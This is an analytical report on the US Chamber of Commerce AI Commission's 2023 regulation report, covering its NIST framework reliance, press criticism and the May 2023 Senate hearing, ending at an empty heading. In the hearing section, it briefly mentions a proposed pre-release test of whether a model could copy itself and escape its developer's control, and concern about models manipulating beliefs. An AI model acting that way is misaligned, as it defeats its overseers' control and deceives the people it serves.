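# The US Chamber of Commerce AI Commission's 2023 report: reception and influence

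## What the report proposed and how it relied on the NIST framework

On 9 March 2023, a commission of the US Chamber of Commerce published a report calling on the United States to regulate artificial intelligence. The Chamber is a private federation of businesses, not part of the government, and is the largest business lobby in the country. Its commission wanted risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for riskier AI applications, and wanted it to rely mostly on existing laws and agencies. Congress had passed no general law on AI at that point, and the commission considered a failure to regulate a threat to the economy.

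The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation*, runs to nearly 120 pages and covers regulation, the workforce, patents and military AI. Only the chapters on regulation bear on later AI law, and they rely on a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published six weeks earlier.

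### Origin and method

The Chamber launched the Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation (the Commission) in January 2022. Former US Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Mike Ferguson, a New Jersey Republican, chaired it. The other ten commissioners came from companies, universities and think tanks. The Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm, ran the project.

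In 2022 the Commission held five field hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and heard from more than 87 witnesses. They included doctors from the Cleveland Clinic, a Teamsters official, a NATO innovation official and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. The Commission also issued three public requests for information on how to define AI, how to balance fairness with innovation, and how AI would affect the workforce.

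C_TEC answered these requests, and a large share of the footnotes in the chapter on regulation cite its answers. The Chamber's own policy staff were among the most-cited sources, although the Chamber described the Commission as independent and the cover carries a notice that the report reflects only the Commission's views. Both may well be accurate.

The dates matter for what follows:

- January 2022: the Chamber launches the Commission.
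- March to July 2022: the Commission holds its five hearings.
- October 2022: the White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 26 January 2023: NIST releases its AI Risk Management Framework.
- 9 March 2023: the Commission publishes its report.

The last hearing took place about four months before ChatGPT came out, and the report mentions generative AI only briefly. The introduction lists ChatGPT beside Alexa, Siri and smart TVs, and a later passage describes generative models as a problem that cuts across agencies. Most of the regulatory scheme addresses older kinds of products, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps hospitals sort patients.

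### The five pillars

The executive summary lists the pillars as efficiency, neutrality, proportionality, collegiality and flexibility. The body of the report restates them as instructions, which are easier to follow.

The Commission recommended that policymakers start with existing law. Statutes on discrimination, consumer protection, civil rights, copyright and privacy apply to companies whether or not they use AI, and the Commission wanted agencies to enforce them. Legislators would also learn from this enforcement where existing law fails.

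The Commission recommended that Congress and the states legislate only to fill gaps in existing law, an approach it called "as-necessary". It named some gaps it already saw: regulators lack the information they need to enforce existing law, some statutes do not fit the speed and scale of AI, and a few situations are entirely new. Its case for restraint rests on an analogy with the internet, which in its view might have stalled under heavy early regulation, but it asserted this central analogy in one short paragraph. The chapter on competitiveness repeats the analogy, relying on an opinion article by Adam Thierer, one of the commissioners.

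The Commission's preference for narrow rules also led it to support what it called technology neutrality, the principle that laws should address the "applications and outcomes of AI, not the technologies themselves." Under this use-based regulation, rules apply to what someone does with an AI system, not to the underlying model.

The third pillar is the risk-based approach. The Commission thought industry could write its own best practices, codes of conduct and impact assessments for low-risk applications. Higher-risk applications might face new legal requirements, depending on the use, the people affected and the roles of the companies involved. The Commission conceded that someone has to decide what counts as risky and that the answer changes over time. It accepted these difficulties partly because the European Union and Canada were also drafting risk-based laws, and a similar American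 approach would fit with theirs.

Under the fourth pillar, each agency would regulate AI in its own field while a central body kept the agencies consistent. Under the fifth, government would encourage soft law (non-binding standards, codes and best practices), which companies, technical experts, civil society and government would develop together. The Commission expected that because AI changes so fast, "the U.S. will largely rely on self-policing and self-regulation." It added that new laws might still be necessary to protect the public.

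### Deepfakes as a worked case

The Commission gave one example of how to fill a gap in the law. People often use deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or videos, as revenge porn. In early 2023, almost every state prohibited sharing revenge porn, but few laws dealt with deepfakes used in this way. The Commission proposed amending the state statutes to cover fabricated images.

The example illustrates the first two pillars and the idea of neutrality. A legislator looks for existing law, finds a statute that nearly fits, and adds what is missing. The amended offense applies to the person who shares the image, whatever software produced it. The legislator does not need to define artificial intelligence. The report devotes a chapter to that task but does not settle on a definition.

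The other pillars matter less in this example. A risk classification is unnecessary for conduct that is already a crime when the image is real, and federal agencies have little to coordinate when the statutes are state laws. Soft law might play a role if the makers of image generators agreed to block such requests, though the Commission did not extend the example to this. The case is also easy because one person deliberately harms another and a law already prohibits almost the same act. It leaves open what obligations the developer of the image generator has, a question that becomes harder to avoid once a single model has thousands of uses.

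### A coordinating committee in place of a new regulator

In its fourth pillar, the Commission suggested that Congress "may consider" a central body for AI standards and rules. The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. A lead agency with technical expertise would chair the new body. Member agencies would send officials with real authority and dedicated resources, possibly the officials whom a 2020 executive order had already made responsible for AI within their agencies. NIST would help keep definitions and standards consistent.

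The proposed committee would differ from a new AI regulator because the Commission specified no powers for it over companies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would continue to regulate medical devices that contain AI, financial regulators would continue to supervise banks that use it, and the committee would keep their rules from contradicting one another. The comparison with CFIUS is loose, because CFIUS examines individual transactions and the Commission did not propose that its committee examine individual AI systems.

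Some witnesses urged the Commission to support stronger AI regulation modeled on the FDA, and the report records the suggestion that the country should "bottle the FDA." They argued that drugs and medical devices are also complicated and potentially deadly, and that overseeing them takes an organization of experts with a broad mission. The Commission answered that slow FDA reviews often hold back lifesaving treatments. Its recommendations included neither a central expert regulator nor any form of licensing, under which a developer would need government permission before releasing a model.

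### What it asked for on high-risk uses

The Commission made its most specific requests in a section titled "Recommendations for an AI Regulatory Framework." It sorted AI uses into low to medium risk, high risk and unacceptable risk. Its candidates for high risk, which it took from civil society groups, were uses that affect legal rights, safety or freedom, or access to housing, education, employment and health care.

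A use in one of these areas would not automatically be high-risk. The Commission criticized the EU's draft AI Act for listing eight fields in advance and, as the Commission read it, classifying everything within them as high-risk. It wanted the classification to depend on the effect on individuals and communities. A company working in one of the named areas would have to carry out an impact assessment to determine whether its particular use was high-risk. This legal requirement is probably the most demanding item in the report.

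The Commission declined to recommend mandatory audits by outside firms. It objected that technical standards for auditing AI were still in development, that no professional body trained or governed AI auditors, and that a company could shop for an auditor with lenient methods. These were fair objections in early 2023, but without outside audits, companies assess themselves and have an obvious interest in a low score. The Commission partly addressed this by saying that disclosure rules "may be necessary" so that agencies, or a third party such as NIST, could evaluate the assessments. It also raised the idea of safe harbors, which would legally protect companies that do thorough checks.

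If a use counted as high-risk, the law would require developers and deployers, rather than users, to meet safeguard and disclosure requirements before the system could reach the public. (The printed text says "proscribe" these requirements, evidently a mistake for "prescribe.") The Commission did not list the safeguards. It opposed categorical bans except on conduct that is already illegal or on extremes such as those in the EU draft, which included social scoring. It allowed one further exception, for areas of AI that the government might need to keep under its own control, as it does nuclear technology. The chapter contains little else that bears on catastrophic risk.

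The Commission separately asked for legislation to distinguish the provider of an AI system from the customer who deploys it. It argued that the deployer decides when to use the tool, what data to give it and what to do with the results. This distinction makes sense for a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose software, but it also moves responsibility away from the original developer, who may be the only party able to fix a fault in the model.

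The Commission also took its recommendation that people receive notice and an explanation when an automated system affects them directly from the White House Blueprint. Yet in its launch-day press release, *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce contrasted the report with the Blueprint, which it said hampered American competitiveness and defined AI too broadly. The two documents were closer than the press release suggested, at least on what job applicants should be told.

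### Enforcement and state law

On enforcement, the Commission mainly asked for agencies to get more money, staff and technical expertise to apply the rules they already had. It cited a December 2022 review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which found that the government was carrying out its legal duties on AI weakly and inconsistently. The Commission also wanted other agencies to explain how older statutes apply to AI, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already done, and to consult industry, civil society and academia in the process.

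The report also asked for one new binding tool, a disclosure requirement. AI systems can be opaque, and a regulator who cannot see how a system reached a decision may be unable to tell whether the decision broke the law. The Commission therefore wrote that regulation "is necessary to mandate some form of information and disclosure requirements." The recommendations set no penalties and give injured people no new right to sue. One heading includes the words "redress, and remediation," but the text beneath it covers notices, requests for an accommodation and requests for information about one's data.

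The U.S. Chamber of Commerce report describes state and local rules as an "uneven patchwork" and predicts more of them if Washington fails to act. Several participants in the hearings objected that conflicting requirements make compliance hard, and C_TEC made a similar point about cost and uncertainty. Such complaints usually precede a call for preemption, under which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, but neither the report's five pillars nor its regulatory recommendations ask Congress to preempt state AI laws.

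The Commission relied on state legislatures for its deepfake remedy and wanted the federal government to encourage states to adopt federal standards for government purchasing of AI. It also told Congress to learn from New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires independent bias audits. The report did not recommend federal preemption of state laws, though it is reasonable to infer that a business lobby unhappy with a patchwork of laws would welcome it.

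### The NIST framework and the report's debt to it

The AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is a guide for organizations that build or use AI. Nobody has to follow it. NIST wrote it after a public request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops, and defined risk in the standard way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The core of the framework consists of four functions:

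- Govern: set up the policies and responsibilities through which the organization handles AI risk.
- Map: establish the context in which a system will operate, including whether AI is appropriate there at all.
- Measure: test the system and track its risks with quantitative or qualitative methods.
- Manage: put resources into the risks that the earlier work has identified, and keep doing so.

Under the framework, for example, an employer considering a résumé-screening tool would put someone in charge of it, work out which applicants it could harm, test for differences between groups, and then fix, limit or drop the tool. The employer would still decide how much risk to accept.

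The Chamber had been involved with the framework for years before its Commission reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) described this involvement in a June 2023 letter to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, who had asked how businesses were putting the framework into practice. Tom Quaadman of C_TEC, who signed the letter, wrote that the Chamber first called for such a framework in 2020 and then supported the law that required NIST to produce one. The Chamber answered all four of NIST's requests for comment between September 2021 and September 2022, and it spoke at the framework's launch in January 2023. When the Commission released its report six weeks later, it asked NIST to give the opening remarks.

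The letter is the Chamber's own account of its involvement, addressed to legislators it hoped to persuade. The dated submissions make that involvement credible. The letter's only evidence of how much they changed NIST's text is a footnote saying that NIST cited the Chamber several times in a summary of the first round of comments.

Quaadman also wrote that the framework had played "a vital role" in the Commission's report, and accurately quoted the sentence that best defines the connection: for lower-risk uses of AI, soft law such as the NIST AI RMF "should supplement rules and standards." But other passages in the report gave soft law a larger role. A few pages later, the Commission recommended industry frameworks "as an alternative to rulemaking," rather than just a supplement. It also wanted the NIST framework to inform legislation and to help lawmakers divide responsibility between developers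 and deployers. In the chapter on national security, it urged the Pentagon to adopt the framework, particularly for the "highest-risk applications and systems."

The report is inconsistent about whether the NIST framework was finished. One chapter gives its release date as 26 January 2023, but the regulatory recommendations describe it as still under development, presumably because that section was written earlier and not updated. The error affects the Commission's case against mandatory outside audits, which rested partly on the framework being unfinished. Most of that case still holds, because a voluntary guide is not an auditing standard and the work of the international standards bodies was still at an early stage.

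The Commission took its vocabulary of risk, its list of the parties involved in an AI system and an existing body of soft law from NIST. It added a view of when legal requirements should apply. NIST lets organizations rank their own risks, whereas the Commission wanted Congress to require impact assessments in named areas and to attach duties to uses found to be high-risk. It also proposed an arrangement of agencies for oversight and funding for enforcement. These additions are useful for tracing the report's influence. A later bill that cites the NIST framework may not have been influenced by the Commission at all, since the framework came first and had many other advocates.

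## Press coverage and criticism in 2023

Launch coverage of the report was brief and mostly paraphrased the executive summary. Reporters added one interpretation, that the Chamber had changed its attitude to regulation. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* called the report "a departure from the business lobbying group's typical anti-regulatory stance." The article also cautioned that the Chamber had left room for broad exceptions. It repeated the Chamber's forecast that AI would add $13 trillion to global growth by 2030, which the report's foreword gives without a source.

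PYMNTS's *Chamber of Commerce Predicts 'Virtually Every' Business Will Use AI* made the point about a departure in nearly the same words. It added that over the previous year or so, the Chamber had joined large technology companies in fighting antitrust measures and had sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleging regulatory overreach. The lawsuit is in tension with the report, because the Commission wanted existing agencies to police AI under existing statutes and cited the FTC's guidance as an example of how to do so. PYMNTS, which covers payments and online commerce, then turned to automation in banking.

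The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) published a neutral summary of a few sentences. All three outlets attributed the call for regulation to the Chamber itself, although the notice on the cover attributes the report's views only to the Commission. The mistake is understandable because David Hirschmann, who headed C_TEC, wrote the foreword and pledged there to speed up "urgent efforts by business and government to enact AI policies." He did not endorse any particular recommendation.

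The R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*, published on launch day, was the warmest response. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank, wrote the piece. He had helped write the report as one of the ten commissioners, a role he disclosed to readers.

Thierer's argument was about speed. Products in print or broadcasting once changed over years or decades, he wrote, while digital products change over weeks and months, so fixed rules imposed from above will not keep up. He preferred guidance that agencies revise as they learn, and he liked that NIST had numbered its framework "Version 1.0," as if it were software. His precedent was the federal government's series of guidance documents on driverless cars. (He credited these to the Department of Commerce, but the Department of Transportation issued them.)

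He concluded that the report and the NIST framework together represented a "uniquely American approach to AI policy." That fairly describes the contrast with the EU and China, but it fits comparisons with other countries less well. The Commission saw a consensus on risk-based rules forming in the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU, and described the British and Singaporean frameworks as flexible and friendly to innovation. Britain planned to leave AI to each sector's regulators, which is close to what the Commission wanted.

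None of these four pieces quoted a critic of the report, or anyone from a union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organization.

### How far the report departed from the Chamber's usual position

The report departed from the Chamber's usual position more in its rhetoric than in its substance. Among its key takeaways, the Commission wrote that a failure to regulate AI "will harm the economy" and could diminish individual rights. Few people would expect to read that in a Chamber publication. But the Commission also predicted that the country would rely mostly on companies to police themselves, and the report repeats that prediction in large type.

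The two statements are compatible because the Commission used "regulation" loosely. Its five pillars of AI regulation include enforcing old statutes and encouraging voluntary codes, neither of which requires a new law. Congress could follow much of the advice while passing very little legislation, but it would still have to legislate for the impact assessments and disclosures that the Commission wanted for sensitive uses.

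The Commission's reasons for wanting rules could also suit a business lobby, since they included the idea that regulation helps to sell AI. The Commission warned that too little regulation could lead to legal uncertainty, low adoption and harm to society. Hirschmann similarly wrote in the foreword that "for Americans to reap the benefits of AI, people must trust it."

The Chamber's C_TEC had already published its own AI principles, and the Chamber had been asking for a framework like NIST's since 2020. Companies had publicly supported regulation at least as strongly. The Commission quoted Google's statement that AI is "too important not to regulate."

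The report was therefore a "departure" in that the Chamber sponsored a call for some binding rules on a new technology, but this did not mean that the Chamber had come to support a powerful regulator.

### The charge of industry bias

The obvious objection to a business lobby's report on regulation is that it will favor business. The membership of the Commission gives this some support. Five of the ten commissioners below the co-chairs worked for companies:

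- Christina Montgomery, IBM
- Rachel Gillum, Salesforce
- Osonde Osoba, LinkedIn
- Shekar Katuri, Bank of America
- Jerry Jones, LiveRamp

Two more were academics, Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin and Conrad Tucker of Carnegie Mellon University. The other three came from think tanks: Thierer, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution and Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute. Hirschmann described the Commission as a mix of the private sector, academia and civil society. This description is accurate if think tanks count as civil society, but no commissioner came from a union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organization.

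The report's footnotes are stronger evidence than the Commission's membership. Of the 149 footnotes in the chapter on AI regulation, 32, or a little over a fifth, cite C_TEC's own submissions to the Commission. Nine more cite responses to the Commission's requests for information without naming who wrote them.

To its credit, the Commission often names C_TEC when it uses these submissions, but not always. It writes in the chapter that "some" people criticized proposals to set quality standards for data, that "some respondents" thought the goal should be to reduce the harm from bias rather than to eliminate bias, and that "many" wanted duties to explain a system's logic to apply only to high-risk uses. The footnotes for all three claims cite only C_TEC, the Commission's host. Other people may well have held these views, but a reader who skips the footnotes would think that the Commission was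 drawing on a range of sources.

The Commission also relied heavily on one corporate witness, Evangelos Razis, a senior manager at Workday, who appears in twelve footnotes in the same chapter. It cited his testimony for the claim that most Americans want oversight of algorithms, its case for risk-based rules, its contrast between impact assessments and outside audits, and its distinction between companies that provide AI and those that deploy it. Workday sells human-resources software, including hiring tools. Mandatory outside audits could have covered its products, and sharply separating providers from deployers would have moved some responsibility to its customers. Razis's arguments could still be right, but the Commission did not point out his employer's interest in them.

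In a smaller example, the passage on privacy law quotes "one commenter" at the Cleveland hearing to describe how the United States, Europe and China treat personal data. The footnote identifies the commenter as Jerry Jones, who was himself a commissioner and the chief ethics and legal officer of LiveRamp, a data company.

The Commission has a reasonable defense. Its co-chairs came from both parties, and the report includes another notice that its opinions are not those of the authors' employers. The Commission heard from professors at Oxford, Stanford and other universities, from Doug Bloch of the Teamsters union and from Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

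Some company witnesses asked for more regulation than the Commission was willing to recommend. Melissa Kargiannakis, a start-up founder, was the main source for the suggestion that AI regulation should copy the Food and Drug Administration. The advocate the Commission cited for mandatory independent audits was Julie Dawson, the policy chief of the British company Yoti.

The Commission invited both Snow and Bloch to testify, but its report has no footnotes citing Snow's testimony and three citing Bloch's, all in the workforce chapter. The report also prints in large type Bloch's remark that talk of a "robot apocalypse" and of robots taking workers' jobs was hyperbole. In his next sentence, he warned that the bigger threat to his members was software that would supervise them. He wanted workers to respond with collective bargaining and government regulation. The main text includes this warning,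 but the Commission's workforce recommendations are mostly about education, retraining, visas and better data on the labor market.

On page 73 of its report, the Commission acknowledged that many civil-society organizations object to risk-based regulation, the report's central idea, because they believe it fails to address grave risks to fundamental rights. These groups wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before anyone used a hiring tool, for example, its maker would have to show that the tool does not violate applicants' rights, rather than assess the company's own operational risk.

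This is a serious objection, and the Commission described it fairly but did not name any of the organizations or answer them. The next paragraph begins "Regardless of the approach" and turns to the value of collaboration. The Commission did give the critics part of what they wanted by asking for safeguards before a high-risk system reached the public, but the company would still assess whether its own system is high-risk.

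The charge of bias is partly right. The Commission asked for mandatory disclosure and impact assessments that many companies would rather avoid, so it did not simply speak for industry. But on the contested details, it usually chose the option that would cost business less, and it often relied on the Chamber's staff or a company with a stake in the answer.

### Catastrophic and frontier risk

Another criticism is that the Commission overlooked the most extreme dangers. These include catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI) and the particular risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The vocabulary of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce report is one indication of how little attention it gave these dangers.

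| Term | Uses | Subject of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| "catastrophic" | 1 | Failures of military AI (page 66) |
| "generative" | 1 | Coordination between agencies (page 31) |
| "ChatGPT" | 1 | Examples of everyday AI (page 17) |
| "large language models" | 1 | Access to large data sets (page 88) |
| "existential," "frontier," "foundation model" | 0 | |

(The file name of the Chamber's online copy carries the date 15 May 2023, so the March text may have differed slightly.)

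The Commission wrote that modern machine-learning systems often "fail in unpredictable and unknowable ways," with potentially catastrophic consequences for the armed forces. It wanted the government to invest heavily in new ways of testing military AI and to promote international norms of openness about such tests, partly to stop an accident from escalating into a conflict.

The Commission's case for testing AI weapons is an argument about AI safety, and it also applies to civilian systems. If modern AI systems fail unpredictably, so do those that run a power grid or write software. The Commission recommended no comparable testing program for civilian AI.

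The structure of the Commission's proposal is a better guide to the dangers it addresses than a word count, because a report can address a danger without using the usual name for it. The Commission wanted regulators to classify each use of AI by its impact on individuals and communities. This works well for a bank's loan software, which makes decisions about identifiable people, but less well for a general-purpose model that could help one user write a cover letter and another attack a computer network. Such a model has no single use to classify before its release, and the people it might harm may have no contact with it.

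The Commission briefly considered general-purpose products. It assumed that a developer could offer an adaptable tool for low-risk purposes, and that any danger would come from how a customer chose to use it. People who worry about frontier models think some of the danger is already in the model, as abilities that its developer did not intend or has not discovered. Rules that apply only to uses would not address that danger. The Commission also worried that strict rules would discourage companies from building high-risk systems, many of which it considered critical to innovation and national security.

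The best defense of the Commission is that it did its research months before ChatGPT was released. It held its hearings between 10 March and 21 July 2022, and the submissions it cited date from February and April of that year. Even NIST, which had far more technical staff, did not publish guidance specifically on generative AI until July 2024.

This reply is a better defense of the hearings than of the report. The Commission was still revising the text in early 2023, since the report mentions ChatGPT and gives the date NIST released its framework. The subject also predated 2022, as Stanford researchers had introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for large models that developers adapt to many purposes. The Commission also had suitable witnesses. Miles Brundage of OpenAI testified in Palo Alto, as did Jonathan Stray of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping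 advanced AI under human control. The report cites Stray once, on transparency, and does not cite Brundage.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, five days after the Commission published its report. The model was considerably more capable than the one that first powered ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, issued an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Commission had cited the institute twice, both times for a paper on what European legislators could learn from NIST.

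The letter also proposed policies, including new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, whereas the Commission wanted to rely on existing agencies and a coordinating committee. The letter called for a system of auditing and certification, but the Commission thought mandatory outside audits were premature. The letter also called for governments to track highly capable models and large concentrations of computing power. The Commission had no equivalent proposal because it wanted laws to apply regardless of the underlying technology. The two documents were closest on public funding for safety, though the Commission's request covered only the testing of military systems.

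On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate to license powerful models.

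The statement proposed no policy, so it contradicted none of the Commission's recommendations, but it differed from the report on which dangers matter most. The Commission had focused mainly on bias, privacy, jobs and competition with China, and had mentioned nuclear technology only in passing, as an exception to its case against bans.

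## The report at the May 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023, about ten weeks after the Commission published its report, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence." Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who often criticizes AI systems.

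Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had to do better on AI. Many of his colleagues, including four senators from outside the subcommittee, repeated the point over the next three hours.

The Chamber sent the Commission's report to the subcommittee, and Montgomery, who testified at the hearing, had served on the Commission.

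### The Chamber's submission and the printed record

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to Blumenthal and Hawley on 15 May, the day before the hearing, and submitted the report "for the record." Tom Quaadman of C_TEC, who signed the letter, hoped that the findings would "serve as pillars for future legislative and regulatory action." He did not mention ChatGPT, licensing or a new agency, topics that took up much of the next morning's hearing. The Chamber's online copy of the report is probably the one submitted with the letter, since its file name has the same date.

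The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists ten documents that Blumenthal submitted. The US Chamber's letter and the Commission's report are not among them. The documents came from eight sources, including the Future of Life Institute, the Association for Computing Machinery, Stability AI, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group unrelated to the US Chamber.

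The staff may have overlooked the submission or decided against printing it. Length does not explain the omission, since a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy takes up more than 1,200 pages of the record. Timing does not explain it either, since Blumenthal kept the record open for a week and the list includes a letter dated 22 May. The Chamber published a second copy of the letter from Quaadman (2023) on its website on 17 May, and even that date would have been early enough.

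No senator or witness mentioned the Commission's report during the hearing. The words "Chamber of Commerce" occur once in the transcript, when Blumenthal introduces Montgomery and mentions that she belongs to the Chamber's AI Commission. The text edition of the record omits the scanned appendix, so one of the submissions printed there could still cite the report.

These absences are good evidence that the report played no open part in the discussion, but only weak evidence that congressional staff had not read it beforehand, because staff can read a document without their senator citing it or the committee printing it. Blumenthal's introduction does not show that he or his staff had read the report, since he could have taken the detail from Montgomery's biography.

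### What the three witnesses proposed

Altman suggested that the government require licensing and testing for the development and release of AI models "above a threshold of capabilities." When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could revoke the license. He also proposed that each model have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and that independent experts audit compliance.

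Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to list capabilities, and gave two offhand examples: manipulating a person's behavior or beliefs, and helping to create novel biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

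Altman also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what existing models could do. This fits poorly with his first example, a threshold based on manipulation. That threshold might already have covered GPT-4, since earlier in the hearing he had called current models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns.

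Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, modeled on the FDA's. A developer would have to make a "safety case" that the benefits of its product outweighed the harms, and independent scientists would examine that case. An agency would then monitor the product and could recall it. His main concern was companies releasing systems to 100 million people without any external review. The Commission had declined to adopt similar proposals from its own witnesses.

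In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation," IBM's name for use-based regulation. She compared AI to a wrench, which a worker can use to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend mainly on how people use them, not on the wrench. She thought generative AI had led some people to abandon use-based regulation in favor of regulating "AI in a vacuum, rather than its application," which she called "a serious error."

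Her written testimony contains one exception to her principle. She wanted the law to require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. This requirement would apply to the model itself, before anyone had chosen a use for it.

### How closely Montgomery followed the Commission

Montgomery's proposals overlap heavily with the report she had helped to write, but they differ on some details that matter to companies.

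| Montgomery's proposal | Closest part of the report | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not the technology | Neutrality pillar | Little |
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | Proportionality pillar | Little |
| Clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk | List of sensitive areas, such as housing and employment | The Commission wanted to classify each use by its impact |
| Disclosure to consumers and about models | Notice to affected people and disclosure for enforcement | Montgomery specifically included training data |
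| Impact assessments for higher-risk uses | Impact assessments in the sensitive areas | The Commission wanted assessments to determine whether a use was high-risk |

Montgomery's plan would give companies more certainty but less discretion than the Commission's. Under her plan, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could learn from official guidance that hiring is a high-risk use, and would then have to test for bias. Under the Commission's plan, the company would first assess its own product and might conclude that the risk was low.

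She was also friendlier than the Commission to the European Union's draft AI Act. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that the draft's approach "makes a ton of sense," and when Kennedy pressed her for specific rules, she pointed to its bans on the most dangerous uses. The Commission had criticized the draft's predefined categories and opposed most bans.

Late in the hearing, Montgomery said that "AI is not a shield," the closest match to the report's wording. She explained that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible whether it used a tool or a human to make the decision. The first pillar of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce report similarly states that AI "cannot hide or shield human behavior." The metaphor is too common to show that she took it from the report.

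IBM's own history better explains the overlap. Montgomery told Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, that the company had called for precision regulation for years and that "this is not a new position." IBM had published a paper making the case in January 2020, two years before the Chamber launched the Commission. Montgomery's written testimony cites IBM's policy papers and never mentions the Chamber or its report. If ideas passed between IBM and the Commission, they may well have come from IBM.

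After the hearing, Montgomery (2023) moved closer to the report in one respect. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, she supported a way to find gaps in the existing regulatory system, much like the Commission's plan for new legislation. But in the same list she asked for federal preemption of similar state laws, which the Commission had not recommended.

### The argument over a new agency

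The witnesses disagreed most clearly about who should enforce the rules. Durbin asked Marcus which existing agency could handle the dangers he had described. Marcus said the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission could help, but he thought the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization because the risks were so numerous and the subject so technical. He thought AI was too complicated and fast-moving to stick "to only existing law" and let each agency act on its own. The approach he rejected was close to the AI Commission's, though the AI Commission had also proposed a coordinating committee.

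Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools, noting that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license. He asked all three witnesses whether they agreed. Altman and Marcus did. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and preferred to build on existing regulators. When Graham asked directly whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she replied, "I don't think so." On whether AI tools should need licenses, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes." Graham said he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

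Montgomery told Coons that regulators already had authority in their own fields, and that she did not want action on present harms delayed while an agency was set up. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. The Commission had made a similar concession about regulators' resources.

She was more open to a new agency when questioned by Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, than she had been with Graham. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine the need for a specific, nimble AI agency alongside existing regulators. She said, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she spoke of giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand emerging risks, and again said yes. Unlike Altman, however,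 she never endorsed an agency to license models.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" needed an agency. He then asked about the dangers of creating one. Altman worried that regulation might slow American companies while China advanced, or burden small firms with rules that only a company like OpenAI could handle. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape rules that keep out competitors but change little else. Montgomery feared companies might escape responsibility for present harms while Congress debated the agency.

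The subcommittee's two leaders were more doubtful. Blumenthal said that Congress could create ten agencies and companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked enough money and scientific expertise. He did not reject the idea, and later said that Congress's slow pace might be a reason to have an agency. Hawley thought agencies usually ended up under the control of the industries they regulated. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that current law has gaps.

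IBM also responded inconsistently to Hawley's proposal. When Blumenthal suggested to Montgomery that the duty of care she favored would fit a private right to sue, she said, "Yes, that's exactly right." In her written answers three weeks later, she supported enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action."

Despite their doubts, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework that September that included licensing by an independent body.

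### One chatbot under both schemes
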